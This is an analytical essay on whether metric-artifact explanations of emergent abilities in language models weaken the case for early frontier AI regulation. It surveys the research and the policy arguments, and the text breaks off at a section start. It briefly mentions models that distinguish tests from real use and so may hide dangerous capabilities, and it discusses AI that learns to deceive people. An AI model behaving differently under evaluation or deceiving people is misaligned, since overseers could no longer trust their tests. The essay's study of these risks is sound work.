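# Whether metric-artifact explanations of emergent AI abilities weaken the precautionary case for frontier regulation

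## The argument from surprise and the challenge to it

Emergent abilities are skills that large AI models display and smaller models of the same kind appear to lack. By 2022 researchers had collected dozens of cases in which smaller models scored near zero on a task, or no better than guessing, and a larger model did well. Some policy researchers argued from this pattern that governments should regulate frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, before anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous. They reasoned that if the ability to do arithmetic can appear without warning, so might the ability to help a novice build a weapon. In 2023 three computer scientists at Stanford University argued that the jumps come from how researchers score the models, and that the models themselves improve steadily. How much this explanation weakens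 the case for early regulation depends on how much that case relied on surprise.

### Models, loss and scores

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford thesis (Kearns, 2025), describes language models as machine-learning systems that learn to predict the next word in a sequence. Strictly, they predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A developer begins with a neural network, a mathematical function whose adjustable values (parameters) are random at the start. The largest models have billions of parameters and possibly trillions. The developer then runs text from the internet through the network, and a training algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Nobody enters facts or skills by hand. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University,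 stresses that programmers therefore specify how the network learns and find out what it can do by testing it afterwards.

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The average loss over a large body of text falls very regularly as models grow. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that decline, relating loss to the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the computing power. It is usually a power law, under which every tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by the same proportion. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out that this regularity helps developers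 justify paying for the next model, because they can work out in advance roughly how much better it will predict text.

Users and regulators care less about a model's loss than about its downstream capabilities, such as whether it can add, translate, write working code or plan a cyberattack. Researchers measure these with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a metric, which is the rule that turns the model's outputs into a score. The same benchmark can be scored with different metrics. Given a model's answers to a hundred addition problems, one researcher may award a point only when every digit is right, while another may give credit for each correct digit and arrive at a quite different score.

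Benchmark scores also measure capability imperfectly. Kearns lists several reasons, including test questions that appeared in the training data, errors in the answer key, and results that change when only the names in an arithmetic problem differ.

### What makes an ability emergent

Loss falls smoothly, but scores on particular tasks often do not improve as smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues' clearest example was GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Models in the family with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model scored 8% and the 175-billion-parameter model scored 80%. Gopher, a family from DeepMind, showed a similar pattern on a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%. Every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored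 60%. Ganguli and colleagues considered these jumps consistent with the scaling laws, because any one task is a tiny part of what a model does, and performance on it can change a lot while overall performance barely changes. They compared this to the weather, where the temperature on a given day is harder to forecast than the seasonal average.

Most later writers use the definition in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which counts an ability as emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. The paper adds that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. It describes a typical curve in which performance stays close to random up to some threshold of scale, then rises well above random. CSET observed that the one-sentence definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability,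 although the paper's claims depend on both. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), a critique from Stanford, named the two properties sharpness and unpredictability. Sharpness means that performance rises from near zero to high over a small increase in scale, and unpredictability means that the rise can't be foreseen from earlier or smaller models.

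Abruptness and unpredictability can occur separately. Water heated steadily boils abruptly at a known temperature, while a river can shift by a few metres a year and still end up somewhere no surveyor expected. In the 2022 definition, unpredictability depends on the shape of the curve, because a score that stays at zero gives no trend to extrapolate. But that only rules out forecasting by extending the same score, and a forecaster who tracked another quantity might have done better. Wei and colleagues tried this on six tasks and found that loss on the correct answers was already falling among small models whose scores were still near chance. The falling loss did not, however, enable them to predict the scale at which the ability would appear. They also warned that metrics requiring an exact match may hide gradual gains.

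One of their historical examples is a test of whether a word carries the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, given a single worked example, could not beat chance on it. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be at fault, and proposed training a different sort of model of similar size. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same broad design, with about eight times the computation. PaLM scored above chance, so more scale was enough without the change GPT-3's developers had proposed. But scale is not the only thing that determines when an ability appears. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where two older models, each more than twice as large, did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data and differences in design might explain this.

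The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines emergent capabilities as those that appear unexpectedly during training and are hard to forecast even with full knowledge of the training setup. This definition no longer includes sharpness. Showing that the curves are smooth therefore weakens the 2022 concept more than the one now presented to policymakers.

### The case for acting before proof

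At its simplest, precaution means acting against a severe possible harm before anyone has proved that it will occur. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which rules written too early may be useless or harmful, while waiting for firm evidence may leave society exposed. Companies already face this dilemma when they release products. In 2025, several released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

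*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest early argument for putting precaution into law. Its 24 contributors came from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its definition of a frontier model is itself precautionary. It covers highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, because many of the proposed rules apply before anyone knows whether a given model has them.

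Anderljung and colleagues begin their case with what they call the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. Overall performance, measured by loss, has tended to improve smoothly with scale, but specific capabilities can improve quite suddenly, which they illustrated with a chart from Wei and colleagues. A general-purpose model might also be good at so many things that no developer can test for them all, and users keep finding new abilities after release. Telling a model to reason step by step, for example, improved its answers considerably. Customers can also extend a model by training it on their own data or connecting it to tools such as search engines. Ganguli and colleagues described a similar case earlier. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, adapted GPT-3 for the game, and players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss any subject.

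Only the claim about sudden improvement depends on the shape of a curve. Untested tasks and late discoveries by users reflect a failure to look for capabilities thoroughly enough, and they would concern a regulator even if every capability rose in a straight line. Anderljung and colleagues discussed all three problems under one heading, which is understandable in a policy paper but makes it easy to assume that refuting one refutes the others. They acknowledged that the sudden jumps were disputed and responded to the Stanford paper in an appendix.

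Their case also includes two other problems. The Deployment Safety Problem is that developers cannot reliably keep a released model from causing harm, because determined users find ways around the safeguards. The Proliferation Problem is that a dangerous model can spread quickly, through open release, imitation or theft, to people no regulator can control.

In response, they proposed that governments support the writing of safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce compliance, possibly through licences to release or even train a frontier model. The initial standards would have developers assess models for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts test them, set release conditions according to the assessed risk, and keep monitoring the models after release. They considered licensing, the strongest of these measures, suitable only for the highest-risk activities,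 and only where other approaches look inadequate.

### The argument in steps

Put as premises and a conclusion, the precautionary case runs as follows.

1. Frontier models could come to have capabilities that threaten severe harm to the public.
2. Such a capability may arrive unforeseen, because nobody can reliably tell from earlier or smaller models when it will appear.
3. A finished model may have such a capability without its developer or anyone else detecting it.
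4. Remedies that begin only after release come too late to prevent the harm.
5. Therefore rules must apply to frontier models before anyone has proved a particular model dangerous.

The evidence for these premises differs in kind and in how it has changed over time. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities that severe, so premise 1 was a forecast. It looks much less speculative after the biological-weapons tests of 2025.

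Premise 3, on detection, has also grown stronger. CSET noted that tests can generally show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testing could miss a dangerous capability. Premise 4, on late remedies, draws on the problems of deployment safety and proliferation, and on how slowly government acts. The best systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

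The metric-artifact explanation challenges premise 2. On this explanation, apparent jumps arise when researchers apply all-or-nothing or otherwise nonlinear metrics to models that are improving smoothly. If that is right, the best-known evidence for premise 2 loses much of its force, because someone might have extended a curve that rises steadily under a better metric. The explanation also has some bearing on detection, since Schaeffer and colleagues argue that tests with too few questions make weak models look wholly incapable. This helps only with abilities that someone has already written a test for. The explanation does not affect premises 1 and 4.

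Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that emergent abilities give reason to fear that larger models might one day acquire dangerous capabilities "without warning". But they drew no conclusion about regulation, and they said they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. The science committee of the US House of Representatives was less careful and, according to CSET, wrote that the Stanford work had left the 2022 paper "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

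The inference has two steps. The first is that sudden jumps come from discontinuous metrics, so dangerous capabilities are predictable. The second is that because they are predictable, the case for early rules is weaker. The first step extrapolates from test scores that researchers have already plotted to capabilities that no model yet has, some of which nobody has tried to measure. It holds only if someone has a smoothly changing measure of the right capability before the capability arrives, and knows what value of that measure indicates danger. The second step requires the forecast to leave regulators enough warning time (the interval between the first reliable sign of a dangerous capability and its arrival) to put effective rules in place. It also requires the case for early rules to have depended on premise 2, but undetected capabilities and late remedies might have supported much of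 that case without any surprise about timing.

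## How the choice of metric can produce a sudden jump

The metric-artifact explanation starts from a short piece of algebra. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed a family of models whose loss falls smoothly with size, then calculated how those models would score on an all-or-nothing metric. The score stays close to zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply, although nothing changes abruptly inside the models. The researchers then checked whether several published jumps had arisen this way.

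### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

Let N be the number of parameters in a model, and suppose that its loss per token follows a power law:

loss = (N/c)^α

The constant c is positive and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. Schaeffer and colleagues chose this formula for illustration and do not need it to hold exactly. Since the loss is a negative logarithm, undoing the logarithm gives back the probability of the correct token, p:

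p = exp(−loss)

As the model grows, p rises smoothly towards 1.

Now suppose that the answer to a question is L tokens long, like a sum with L digits, and that the researcher awards a point only when every token is right. If the model's chance of getting one token right does not depend on how it did on the others, the chances multiply:

exact match ≈ p^L

Token edit distance is a more forgiving metric. It counts the tokens that someone would have to replace, add or delete to turn the model's answer into the correct one. If the answer has the right length, the expected count is the number of tokens times the error rate:

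edit distance ≈ L × (1 − p)

If a model has a probability p = 0.5 of getting each token right, independently of the others, it gets a whole ten-token answer right about 0.1% of the time (0.5^10). With p = 0.9 this rises to 35%, and with p = 0.98 to 82%. Over the same range, the expected number of wrong tokens falls from 5 to 1 and then to 0.2. Early progress hardly shows under exact match. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two of the five expected wrong tokens but lifts exact match only to about 3%.

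The table below lists six hypothetical models. Each is larger than the one above it by the same factor, chosen to halve the loss.

| Loss per token | Per-token success (p) | Exact match on 10 tokens | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 0.347 | 0.707 | 3% | 2.9 |
| 0.173 | 0.841 | 18% | 1.6 |
| 0.087 | 0.917 | 42% | 0.8 |
| 0.043 | 0.958 | 65% | 0.4 |
| 0.022 | 0.979 | 81% | 0.2 |

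A laboratory that trained all six models would see exact match rise in moderate steps. If it trained only the models in the first, second and fifth rows, it would see 0.1%, 3% and then 65%, and might well report an emergent ability. Real model families often have gaps that wide. PaLM, for instance, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore list sparse sampling of large models as a separate cause of apparent emergence, alongside the metric and test size.

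Longer answers make the rise later and steeper. To get half of all answers completely right, a model needs a per-token success rate of about 87% when answers have 5 tokens, 93% when they have 10, and 99.3% when they have 100. The same formula gives the chance of completing any task in which L steps must all succeed, provided each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. Wei and colleagues had already suggested that something similar might happen in multi-step reasoning problems where only the final answer counts.

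Multiple-choice questions need a different explanation, since the model gives a single answer and there is nothing to multiply. The usual metric awards a point if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. On a question with two options, a model whose probability for the correct one rises from 0.30 to 0.49 has improved a great deal but still scores zero, while at 0.51 it gets the full point. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, generalizes this by describing the benchmark result as how often some continuous underlying score exceeds a threshold. If the questions are all about equally hard for the model, their underlying scores cross the threshold at about the same model size and the benchmark result jumps. If their difficulty varies, they cross at different sizes and the result rises gradually.

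The Brier score has no threshold. For a question with two possible outcomes, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave the correct one, so lower is better. When that probability rises from 0.30 to 0.49, the score improves from 0.49 to 0.26. A further rise to 0.51 improves the score only to 0.24.

### What the algebra assumes

Schaeffer and colleagues state in a footnote that the independence assumption "is not true", but that the approximation reproduces the general shape of the published curves. They add in an appendix that real models do not have a constant error rate per token either. These simplifications affect the exact numbers more than the argument. When mistakes cluster, as when one wrong carry spoils several digits of a sum, a model gets more whole answers right than p^L predicts, so the real curve is less steep, though it still bends in the same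 way.

A more serious assumption is that the loss *on the task in question* falls smoothly. Scaling laws describe average loss over a huge variety of text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that the loss on a particular answer has the same mathematical form as the training loss but need not equal it or move with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, describes a theory in which a model learns many small skills, each of them abruptly. On this theory, the model learns the skills at different times because some are useful in much of the training text and others only rarely, so the average loss declines smoothly even though the loss on each skill drops suddenly.

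A smooth scaling law is therefore compatible with models learning addition either gradually or suddenly. The algebra shows that gradual learning can look sudden when answers are scored by exact match. To find out which happened, a researcher has to look at the models' outputs on addition.

### What a small test cannot register

A model that gets 0.1% of its answers completely right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. The chart then shows a flat line along the bottom, and a reader naturally concludes that the model cannot do the task.

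Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as a limit of resolution and compare it to estimating a coin's chance of landing heads. After one flip, the estimate can only be 0 or 1. After two, it can be 0, 0.5 or 1. In the same way, a test of 100 questions has no possible score between 0% and 1%. Edit distance has much less of this problem because every token contributes. On those same 100 questions, the model writes about 1,000 tokens and gets around 500 right, a count easily distinguished from zero.

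Adding questions solves the problem for a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, but it soon becomes impractical for weaker ones. With p = 0.2, a model would get a ten-token answer right about once in ten million attempts. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes the questions easier instead. The researchers tested models on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and found that scores were indistinguishable from noise until training computation reached about 10^22 operations. They then gave the models the worked solution to each problem with half of its words hidden. Models trained with a thousandth as much computation now scored above 7%, and accuracy rose smoothly as the researchers revealed more words. Completing a half-hidden solution is easier than solving the problem, so this does not show that the small models could do the original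 task, but it does show differences between models that all scored near zero on the original test.

### Rescoring the published jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic, the best-known example of emergence. They used GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had further trained to follow instructions, because outsiders could query these models. The models came in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. After seeing two worked examples, each model multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, the familiar jump appeared on answers of four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with size.

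With more test questions, every model in the family beat chance even under exact match, so the small models had been getting the occasional answer right all along. As the algebra predicts, exact-match scores fell roughly geometrically with answer length, while edit distance rose roughly in proportion to it.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) were not persuaded. In their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, they doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic at all. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. They also object that the chart of the enlarged test plots accuracy on a logarithmic scale, which makes a climb from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle.

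The complaint about the scale is fair about sharpness, since exact-match accuracy on long sums does rise steeply, as the formula predicts. But the rise had looked unpredictable because of the flat line at zero, which disappeared once the test was large enough. The arithmetic results are therefore stronger evidence against unpredictability than against sharpness.

Two tasks in one family of models provide limited evidence, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. They reasoned that if a model family acquires an ability suddenly, the jump should appear under any reasonable metric. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they calculated an emergence score, which divides the gap between the best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next, so a curve that is flat apart from one large rise gets a high score.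 Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most 5 showed possible emergence. They then examined a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, had compiled by hand. Two metrics, multiple-choice grade and exact string match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

These figures depend on the threshold for calling a curve emergent. According to Berti and colleagues, the Stanford team counted a curve only if its emergence score exceeded 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would look like a jump to most people, but their emergence score is only 8.5. The 92% figure also has to be compared with the share of BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that BIG-Bench often scores the same task in several ways and that the other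 metrics showed no emergence. They also raise the problem of multiple comparisons. With some 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, a few curves will probably show a jump by chance.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also rescored the public BIG-Bench outputs of LaMDA, a Google model family. It selected tasks on which LaMDA's scores jumped under the multiple-choice grade and replotted them with the Brier score, which made the jumps disappear.

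Du and colleagues dispute this result, arguing that only improvement beyond the level of uniform guessing should count as ability. This is perhaps the most telling objection in the debate. Consider a four-option exam in which each option is correct equally often. One model always gives option A 100%, and another always gives each option 25%. Neither has learned anything about the questions, but with the Brier score summed over all four options, the first averages 1.5 and the second 0.75. A family of models could therefore improve smoothly from 1.5 to 0.75 merely by becoming less overconfident. Du and colleagues estimate that only the largest LaMDA model did better than uniform guessing on the four tasks plotted, though this relies on a guess about how the Stanford team normalised the scores. If they are right, the smooth curve and the jump both describe the same models accurately, but the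 smooth part of the curve has little to do with the ability in question.

In their last set of tests, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced sudden jumps in image-processing networks, for which they knew of no reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell steadily as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of images whose error was below a chosen cut-off, the ability to reconstruct images appeared suddenly. They got similar jumps by giving credit only when a network identified every handwritten character in a sequence, or every digit in a batch. These tests show that a metric alone can produce a jump, but not whether one produced any particular jump in a language model.

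The paper's wording varies in strength. In the preprint's passage on earlier work, the authors write that metric choice is "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the discussion, they are more careful and stress that they are not "claiming that large language models cannot display emergent abilities". They conclude there that the abilities claimed in four earlier papers were probably a mirage.

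### Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

Wei and colleagues had considered the choice of metric a year earlier and judged it "at best an incomplete explanation" of emergence. When a model's final answers suddenly become correct, its intermediate steps must have improved, and all-or-nothing scoring of the final answer does not explain why they improved when they did. They also noted that emergence occurred on classification tasks, where partial credit is not an issue. The Stanford account of multiple-choice grading can explain jumps on such tasks, because a threshold can create a jump without any compounding, but whether it explains a particular jump depends on how performance on that task changes under a continuous metric.

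On some tasks, the jump remains even when the metric is changed. Jason Wei replied to the critics in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepted that some abilities improve smoothly under another metric, though he thought exact answers mattered for many tasks, and he gave two kinds of counterexample. On a task of transliterating text using the International Phonetic Alphabet, cross-entropy, a continuous measure of the loss on the correct answer, has a large kink where it departs from its earlier trend. On some BIG-Bench tasks, performance still rose sharply at the same model size as before under metrics that give partial credit.

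Wei also mentioned tasks on which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. The formula p^L cannot produce such a curve from steady improvement, because exact match rises whenever p does. Either p fell for a while or something outside the formula affected the score. These are a handful of plots from a few model families, so they show that exceptions exist but not how common they are.

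Du and colleagues gathered more systematic evidence by training more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted performance on 12 benchmarks against training loss instead of size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size. On eight of the benchmarks, performance improved smoothly from the start. The other four were two broad exams (MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese) and two sets of maths word problems, one in each language. On these, every model performed no better than chance until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which performance climbed.

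For the two exams, the turning point stayed in the same place when the analysis was repeated with two continuous metrics, the Brier score and the probability the model gave to the correct option. The maths problems were not tested this way, so the ordinary metric-artifact explanation could still apply to them. The exam curves bend at a threshold that is not very sharp, with performance rising gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. Simple extrapolation is still hard, because before the threshold accuracy stayed at chance and the Brier score, though already improving, had not yet passed the level of uniform guessing.

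Wrong options also explain why a smoothly improving measure can mislead. An earlier study found that models assign steadily higher probability to the correct answers on nearly all BIG-Bench tasks, and presented this as support for gradual improvement. But a model that gets better at producing plausible text will also assign higher probability to plausible wrong answers. In that study, the probabilities of right and wrong options began to diverge only late in training. A measure based only on the right answer's probability would show smooth progress throughout, including the long period when the model could not tell right answers from wrong ones. Schaeffer and other co-authors examined wrong options again in 2024, in a study of why multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast.

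### Chance, and changes inside the model

Nearly all the curves in this debate show one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained 200 small models at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, a number that determines the initial parameters and the order in which the model sees its data.

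At many sizes the models fell into two clusters: some handled the longer sums well and others failed badly, with few in between. The proportion that succeeded rose gradually with model size. A curve drawn from a single seed at each size may look smooth or may jump from the failing cluster to the successful one, depending on which seeds happen to be picked.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match had created the clusters by rescoring the models with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, and the clusters remained. They found the same pattern in real language models from the Qwen family. Training these from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they reset the final layers of each model to random values and trained it further on a mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, each run of the smaller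 model either produced valid multiple-choice answers or failed almost completely. The clusters also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the results came from a single group. General training loss showed no such split.

These results conflict with both the metric-artifact explanation and the usual account of emergence. A given model either has the skill or lacks it, whichever metric is used, but there is no fixed size at which the skill appears. The probability that a training run will produce the skill changes smoothly with size, and a developer that can afford to train only one model of a given size cannot observe that probability. However, the evidence comes from small models, and the smaller Qwen model failed largely because it did not use the answer format. Nobody trains frontier models dozens of times, so how much they vary in this way is unknown.

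Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models to see what happens during a jump. They used Pythia, a family of small open models with copies saved throughout training, with ten seeds for each size. The tasks included repeating a sequence and continuing a pattern, and each required only one correct token, so errors could not compound across tokens. The probability that the model gave to that token stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The jump came at different times for different seeds, and earlier on average in larger models.

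The leap coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on when it predicts the next one. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the version saved just after the leap into the version saved just before it. The earlier version then did the task nearly as well as the later one. This adds to the evidence from the shape of the curve by identifying a change inside the model that is enough to produce most of the improvement.

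Barez and colleagues also describe a continuous measure of how much a model benefits from more preceding text, calculated as its loss at the 500th token of a passage minus its loss at the 50th. This measure shifts abruptly within a narrow stretch of training, while the overall loss shows only a small bump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous statistics of the text that small models produce, including word length and vocabulary.

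All three findings concern sudden change during the training of one model, whereas the 2022 debate was about differences between finished models of different sizes. The two can be related, since a smaller model that learns more slowly may never acquire a skill that a larger one acquires late in training, but a jump of one kind does not prove a jump of the other. An experiment by Gu and co-authors, summarised by Berti and colleagues, matches the 2022 debate more closely. Gu's team mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how well models of different sizes learned the facts. The models' knowledge changed abruptly with size, and the change was visible in the loss itself.

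Berti and colleagues report a newer study in which Sun and Wang analysed more than 5,000 models from a public leaderboard on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transition with size on any of them. The curves were continuous, although several rose and fell. But thousands of models with different designs and training data would not all jump at the same size, and pooling them would smooth out jumps within individual families. The study is therefore good evidence that abilities do not switch on at one universal size, but weaker evidence of what the developer of a particular family will find in its next model.

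### What later work concludes

Researchers who reviewed this evidence in 2025 and 2026 mostly take a middle position. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not others, because sharp transitions also appear in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal workings. They leave open which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism. The two need not match, since many components that each improve gradually can together produce an abrupt change in what the model does. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that carefully chosen metrics reduce the irregularity of benchmark results but do not eliminate it. They cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale.

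Berti and colleagues lean further towards real emergence. Following work by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, they hold that the shape of a curve, smooth or abrupt, cannot establish whether an ability is emergent. Researchers would have to identify a mechanism inside the model that explains the behaviour. Most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list have never been tested this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* proposes a less demanding standard, under which a claim of emergence becomes stronger each time it holds under a different metric, set of test questions or prompt, and when internal measurements also support it.

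Many of the jumps in ability published in 2022 disappear when the same answers are scored with a different metric. GPT-3's arithmetic is the clearest case. Its answers showed a jump when scored by exact match but a steady trend when scored by edit distance, and a larger test showed that models that had scored zero could get some answers right. A smaller number of jumps have held up, mostly in small models or on particular tasks, and nobody has a reliable count of how many more would.

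Even for arithmetic, though, Schaeffer and colleagues found the smooth trend in data they already had. They already had the 175-billion-parameter model's answers when they chose edit distance, and none of their tests predicted that model's score from a curve fitted only to smaller models. They also knew that addition was worth rescoring, because other researchers had already seen large models add.

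## What each side infers for regulation

When Schaeffer and colleagues released their paper in April 2023, more than 1,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments. The signatories objected partly because companies were racing to build "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". The paper advises researchers to choose metrics with care, test on enough questions, allow for chance results and publish their models' outputs. It does not address the proposed pause. Broader conclusions soon followed, some from two of its three authors in interviews.

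### Warning as a reason to wait

Ten days after the paper appeared, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI published *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article that presented the paper as an answer to the fear behind the open letter. Schaeffer granted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, might have huge consequences for society, "but if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The article went further and told readers not to worry about stumbling onto AGI. Sanmi Koyejo, the paper's senior author, made a narrower claim in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, calling the transition to a new ability "much more predictable than people give it credit for".

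The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2024), in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, applied the paper to the fear that AI will learn to deceive people. He had overheard his two small children loudly planning to trick him at hide-and-seek, and he expected any talent for deception in AI to develop as gradually as theirs. He thought the same of harmful uses of AI in general and was confident that "we will have plenty of time to spot issues in advance", provided people keep monitoring AI systems and red-teaming them (attacking them on purpose to find their faults).

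Ng also recalled AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its victory surprised the public, although it followed years of gradual improvement. The example supports his view that progress is gradual, but it also shows that people can anticipate such a result only if they follow the trend, and a government may not.

The closest thing to an official use of the finding was the US House science committee's claim that the Stanford work had "debunked" the 2022 paper. Committee leaders from both parties made the claim in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up an AI safety institute (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research*, 2023). They asked the agency to take care in funding research and did not argue against regulating AI companies.

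Nobody quoted so far, then, argues from the metric finding to a policy of waiting. The argument is still easy to assemble from their remarks and from objections to regulation that other writers make on separate grounds:

1. Under a suitable metric, abilities improve smoothly, so a model that is partway to a dangerous ability will show partial progress.
2. People who watch that progress will have warning before the ability arrives.
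3. With warning, a government can wait without much risk that the danger will catch it unprepared.
4. By waiting, it learns which abilities are dangerous, which models have them and which safeguards work, so it can write better-aimed rules.
5. Early rules have real costs, some of which fall on models that turn out to be harmless.
6. A government should therefore hold off until the measurements show a danger approaching.

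Advocates of regulation accept much of steps 4 and 5. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that waiting would bring better information about the risks, and they expect any legal definition of a frontier model to cover some models that pose no severe danger. They also list harms their own proposals could cause. Compliance costs slow innovation, and licensing could concentrate power in the companies that hold licences. Governments could abuse their new powers, companies could bend the rules in their own favour, and developers might move to countries with laxer ones.

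Other critics would rather regulate what people do with AI than the models themselves. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), these critics argue that developers need freedom to experiment without burdensome licences and layers of technical standards. Doubts about the evidence also support this position. As political leaders considered dramatic measures, a research article from the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a foreign-policy think tank, cautioned that claims of imminent superintelligence were speculative and technically disputed.

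A simple calculation shows what the metric finding adds to these objections. Suppose that a dangerous ability is on its way, and that rules already in force when it arrives would prevent harm H. Let c be the extra cost of having those rules early, and q the chance that the ability arrives without warning. If a warning always leaves enough time to act, a government that waits suffers the harm only when no warning comes. Waiting is then the cheaper choice when

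q × H < c

Suppose H is 100 and c is 10, in the same units. If q is 30%, waiting has an expected loss of 30, which is more than c, so early rules are worthwhile. If the government concludes from the Stanford finding that q is only 5%, the expected loss falls to 5 and waiting becomes the better choice. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who cares deeply about severe harm could change their mind about early rules after reading a paper on metrics.

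The weak version of the argument is that surprise should carry less weight in the decision because q is lower than it seemed in 2022. The strong version, that governments need no early rules at all, is much harder to defend because early rules differ so much in cost. A duty to report large training runs might cost 1 unit and prevent only half the harm, but with q at 5%, it would still save an expected 2.5 units. To reject even that rule, the government would have to be almost certain of getting a warning.

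Google DeepMind holds something like the weak version. Its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), says that general capabilities, measured across many tasks, tend not to make large sudden jumps. It adds that dramatic jumps on single tasks are rare and may be better explained as measurement artifacts. On most tasks with reported emergence, the jump was no larger than 50 percentage points, though that could still take a model from 10% to 60%. The plan also acknowledges that scores on individual tasks are often unpredictable even where the overall score is not. This is a serious limitation if a dangerous ability depends on a few narrow skills that barely affect a broad average. DeepMind made these points while planning for severe risks, so it evidently saw no conflict between expecting gradual progress and preparing early.

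Those who come closer to the strong version expect gradual change for other reasons. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people can keep control of AI without "drastic policy interventions". They rely on the history of earlier technologies, which spread through society slowly and unevenly. Their case would be only slightly weaker if the metric-artifact explanation turned out to be wrong, and a light reporting duty is hardly a drastic intervention.

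### Why a smooth curve may not give usable warning

Anderljung and colleagues answered the Stanford paper in an appendix on scaling laws. They did not dispute that continuous metrics make many jumps disappear, but they gave two reasons for thinking that unexpected capabilities remain a problem for regulators.

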